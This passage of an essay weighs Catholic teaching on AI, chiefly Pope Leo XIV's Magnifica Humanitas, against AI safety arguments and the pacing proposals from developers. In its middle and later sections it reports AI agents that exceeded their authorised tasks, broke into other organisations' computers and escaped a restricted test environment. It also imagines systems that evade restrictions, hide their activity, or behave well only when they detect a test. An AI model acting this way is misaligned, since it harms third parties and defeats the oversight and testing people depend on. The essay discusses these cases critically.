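That is a fair reason to trust the experts less, but the fear didn't begin with the movements Gebru and Torres describe. The mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually, and Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who spent his career far from transhumanist circles, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. In a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers that year, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Most invitees didn't answer, so the survey may overrepresent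 the worried, but the respondents are a much wider group than the readers of LessWrong.

Lewis also noted that each side can use the other's motives to debunk its views. Investors who would lose money if governments slowed AI down have an obvious motive for thinking it safe. If we ignore everyone with a stake in the answer, we still won't know how dangerous AGI would be, and not knowing is a poor reason to build something that might kill everyone.

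### What AI could do by the end of 2026

The direct evidence is also stronger than it was in January 2025, when the Vatican departments called AGI hypothetical. By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. They often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

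AI now matches or exceeds experts on many problems with checkable answers. It does less well on open-ended work, where a good answer is hard to define. No system yet performs every cognitive task that a human can, so on the strict definition AGI remains in the future. But the word "hypothetical" suggests that AGI is remote, and it is no longer reasonable to think of it that way. During tests in 2026, developers and independent evaluators also found AI agents acting well outside their authorised tasks, including breaking into other organisations' computers.

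This evidence supports the claims about planning and unreliable goals much better than it supports Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. An agent that breaks its rules during a test is very different from one that nobody can ever stop, and in these cases people found out what had happened. But the incidents do now give people ordinary reasons to worry about loss of control. An engineer who reads a report of one can ask what a stronger system might do without drawing on the Book of Revelation.

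Asking whether evidence could change someone's mind is as good a test of fears as of hopes. Someone who fears AGI because of the four-step argument should become less afraid if researchers learned to read AI systems' goals reliably and kept finding the goals the developers intended.

### Two ways of losing control

*Antiqua et Nova* warns that humanity may become "enslaved to its own work", which sounds a lot like the fear that people will lose control of AI. In both cases people end up serving something they made to serve them, but the causes are different.

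Francis described to the G7 leaders software that predicts whether a prisoner will offend again. A judge who always follows its predictions, and has forgotten how to decide without them, is enslaved in the Vatican's sense. The problem is her misplaced trust, since the software works as its makers intended and she could still overrule it.

An engineer who distrusts her company's new system might restrict what it can reach and read its logs every morning, yet the system might still get around the restrictions and hide what it is doing. She would have lost control because of how the system behaves, without making an idol of anything, and a change of heart on her part wouldn't restore it. Better restrictions, in turn, wouldn't help the judge, whose software did nothing to evade control.

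The two problems can also make each other worse. People who trust a system give it more access and watch it less carefully, so it has more opportunity to do harm if its goals are wrong. They may also come to depend on it. If a city let one system run its hospitals, water supply and power grid, officials might not dare to switch it off even after discovering that it was pursuing some goal of its own.

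## Whether technical safety work belongs to the technocratic paradigm

Technical safety work includes restricting a new AI system and reading its logs. Much of this work is alignment, which means making AI systems act on the goals and values people intend. A critic could see alignment as one more product of the habits the popes condemn, even though it seems an obvious response to the fear of losing control. In *Laudato si'*, Francis warned against seeking only technical remedies, and the companies that build the most powerful AI systems also do much of the research on making them safe.

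### What Leo says about alignment

The definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions count, a question Leo addresses in paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that we "cannot be satisfied with merely calling for the moralization of machines" (English text from Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*). He argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. He also says politics must be able to slow things down.

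Suppose a dying woman asks a chatbot whether she should end her life with a doctor's help, in a country where that is legal. The chatbot could try to dissuade her, explain her options or decline to discuss it. Someone at the company has to choose the response, or at least write the principles the system will use to work one out. A Catholic bishop and a Dutch doctor would probably choose differently. If the alignment works, everyone who asks gets the company's choice, so better alignment methods make Leo's question more important but don't answer it.

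In paragraph 104, Leo says that no AI is morally neutral, so people must judge how a system is designed as well as how they use it. In paragraph 105, he asks for clear responsibility at every stage, from those who design a system to those who rely on it to make decisions. By that standard, the company couldn't excuse its chatbot's answer by pointing out that the woman had asked.

In paragraph 110, Leo also calls for "disarming" AI. When he presented the encyclical, he said this meant freeing AI from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*. That description is broad enough to cover a commercial race as well as weapons.

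He isn't hostile to engineers, though. In paragraph 111 he appeals directly to developers, which would be pointless if he thought their work was inevitably corrupt. At the end of paragraph 198, in the part about weapons, he welcomes efforts to build sound values into AI systems. He evidently thinks alignment is worth doing but incomplete, which is a much milder view of technical work than Hanby's.

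### Christopher Olah at the Vatican

Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the encyclical's presentation, leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models. He began *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026) by admitting that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named the need to make money and stay at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. Because sincere people feel these pressures too, he asked for informed critics outside the industry and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

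This supports paragraph 107, because people who know that their incentives may distort their judgement have a good reason not to choose everyone's values alone. Olah also said that religion, philosophy and society at large should help decide an AI's character. He admitted that nobody has a mechanism for sharing AI's gains with poor countries.

However, he asked outsiders for criticism and didn't offer them a veto. He said Anthropic and the religious leaders it had consulted shared a conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". That conviction doesn't address whether it should come, or how soon. OSV News found his speech humble and open to collaboration but saw stark differences between the industry he described and what Leo was asking for.

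The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people objected to Olah's presence because they thought it gave a powerful technology company the Vatican's tacit approval. Leo answered by thanking Olah for coming. He called it a "great sign of hope" that people who disagree can still listen to each other, LA Catholics (2026) reported. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, said the Church wanted to listen to those "directly involved in this transformation".

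The better answer is in the encyclical, which attacks the concentration of computing power in private companies. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that Olah considered withdrawing after he read Leo's position on AI. Hale's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, says that the objection was to Leo's statements about machine consciousness, and that Anthropic then lobbied the pope's advisers but Leo kept his position. In his speech, Olah said his team finds internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, though he didn't know what this meant.

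The lobbying is awkward for Anthropic, whose co-founder had asked for critics whom the incentives couldn't influence. Still, the company may sincerely believe the Vatican is wrong about consciousness, and trying to persuade the Vatican is different from buying its approval.

PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reported in October that AI executives were still asking faith leaders for advice, though some experts doubt that making AI morally good is so simple. A company that consults leaders of several faiths may well adopt wiser principles, but it chooses whom to ask and can ignore their advice.

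The problem remains even when a company makes a choice that Leo might like. LA Catholics mentions Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over restrictions on military use of its software. Leo wants people to control weapons, so he would presumably sympathise with some restrictions. But a private company set these, and a competitor could sell the same army a system without them.

### The case against the laboratories

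A critic who starts from *Laudato si'* can point out that the companies offer to protect us from something they are making. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) compared Altman's call for limits on superintelligence to a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion and added, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Francis's example of air conditioners is a close parallel, since they cool a room by heating the street outside.

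Safety research can also speed up the race. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them worried about advanced AI, published a method for training systems to pursue goals that are hard to write as a formula. People compare two of the system's attempts and choose the one they prefer. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT. Millions of people wanted it, and OpenAI's rivals hurried to catch up.

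The critic's most serious point is that successful alignment could itself be dangerous. A superintelligence that reliably did what its owner intended might give that owner more power than any government has ever had. The owner could use it to replace workers, soldiers and officials who might otherwise have refused an order. Better alignment would make this danger worse unless someone also changed who controls the system.

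For now, the companies also decide for themselves when to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic might stop, but the people who would have to decide that AI can't be built safely have spent years and enormous sums on the belief that it can, and Olah had told the pope how such pressures affect people.

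Amodei defends his company's position with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, good researchers join because of it, and other companies copy it to compete for staff. He tells new recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes a "real tension", because the strategy works best for the leading company and being ahead also accelerates the field.

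Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which pushes others to do both. He also thinks Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate. He complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz calls this a belief in "operational excellence". A follower of Guardini would recognise in it the belief that people can master whatever they release if they are competent enough.

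The Vatican accepts part of Amodei's argument, however. He says the danger depends on what builders and societies choose, and is not a fixed probability. When Cardinal Michael Czerny presented the encyclical, he similarly said that the direction of AI "is not written into the technology itself". Amodei and the Vatican disagree about who makes those choices.

### Why safety researchers say the work is necessary

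Safety researchers can argue that an AI system that pursues its own goals would harm everyone, whoever owned it. Sharing out the ownership of AI would meet many of Leo's complaints, but it wouldn't stop a system from pursuing its own goals.

Governments also need technical work to do what Leo asks. If a law forbids companies to train a model unless they can show that they control it, officials need a way to test that claim. If only the company can examine its systems, they have to trust the company. Research like Olah's might eventually let an outside inspector see whether a model is deceptive. A technical tool would then give power to people outside the company, contrary to what the critic expects.

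Francis objected to people who seek *only* a technical remedy, and many safety researchers don't. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies backed an international effort to pace automated AI development. Some researchers outside the companies want far more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

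Lifland can't reasonably be accused of relying on technical fixes. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and that governments should be able to block a dangerous model because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interest against their own.

This reply justifies safety research, but not everything a safety-minded company does. Somebody has to learn how to control powerful AI, but that doesn't mean a particular company should build a more powerful system now. Companies argue that they learn most from the most capable models. That may be true, but it also suits their interests, and researchers still have plenty to learn about existing models.

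### What the developers proposed in November 2026

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals. Amodei of Anthropic presented his as a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He now wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks of each new leading model, with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, through a defined procedure meant to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions.

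Amodei also proposes a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones. He fears that each AI could build its successor without people understanding what is happening. He also wants existing liability law to stay in force, so that a company could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness even if it had followed every rule. Although nobody could collect damages after human extinction, this comes close to the clear responsibility Leo demands.

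Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day just to say hello. Amodei worries that they can't act fast enough. Leo, like Treebeard, would ask others to wait, and the new proposals suggest that Amodei now partly agrees.

OpenAI's proposal starts from a danger that paragraph 107 doesn't cover. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman as writing that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". Leo and OpenAI therefore agree that alignment isn't enough, but Leo fears that a few people will rule through a system that obeys them, while Altman and Brockman fear that even an aligned system could leave people unable to rule themselves. In OpenAI's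 *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human empowerment as their reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting it.

Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Altman and Brockman do say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

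They suggest measuring perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Francis complained that people disregard whatever they can't measure, and perplexity doesn't measure whom a model serves. But an imperfect measure may still be better than none, because a speed limit has to be set as a number.

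The table shows who could stop a company under each measure, which is the point of paragraph 107. The estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses that those for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Who enforces it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
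| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve others | Anthropic | If kept up, full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| A law requires a wait of 60 to 90 days | A government agency, which could lengthen it | About 2 months later for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for office work |
| Companies agree on OpenAI's limits | Nobody named | Impossible to estimate without a first limit |

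The six-week delay achieves little because Anthropic's other research continues meanwhile. Amodei said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and security, so the delay might still be useful. OpenAI says it also stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent got out of a restricted test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". Both companies deserve some credit for slowing down, but they chose to pause and can also choose to resume.

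### One decision about a stronger model

Suppose a company's newest model has passed all its safety tests, and the directors must decide whether to train a much stronger one. Safety researchers and Leo would both tell them the test results aren't enough.

A safety researcher would say that the tests measured the present model, and that a stronger one may have abilities nobody thought to test for, or may behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested. Leo would ask who wrote the tests, whose values the model will carry, and who gains or loses if the directors go ahead. On either view, the company should open its systems to outside examiners, accept that someone else can refuse permission, and take longer than it would like. The delay might harm patients waiting for a cure, though even the king in Bostrom's fable accepted a delay of this kind.

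If independent examiners could show that the stronger model would do exactly what the company intended, a researcher who worried only about loss of control would have no objection left. Leo would still object if a handful of directors decided what a system used by a billion people treats as right. He might agree to the training if the public had a real say in those values and poor countries got a fair share of the benefits.

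A fair vote can't make a machine controllable. Suppose a parliament debates the project for a year, churches and trade unions help choose the values, the profits go to a public fund, and a large majority votes to proceed, but nobody knows whether the model will follow the chosen values. The safety researcher would oppose going ahead. Leo probably would too, since he has warned about systems whose inner workings are unknown, but he would be relying on the researcher's evidence.

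A foreign rival makes the decision harder. If a Chinese company were six months behind, Amodei would slow down but wouldn't stop, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause and use the time to seek a deal. Leo's word "disarm" suggests that he would want to end the race itself, which puts him closer to Lifland. But disarmament normally requires an agreement between both sides and a way to check that neither is cheating. For AI, that would mean inspecting computing centres and measuring what the models in them can do, so the pope's political remedy would need a lot of technical safety work.
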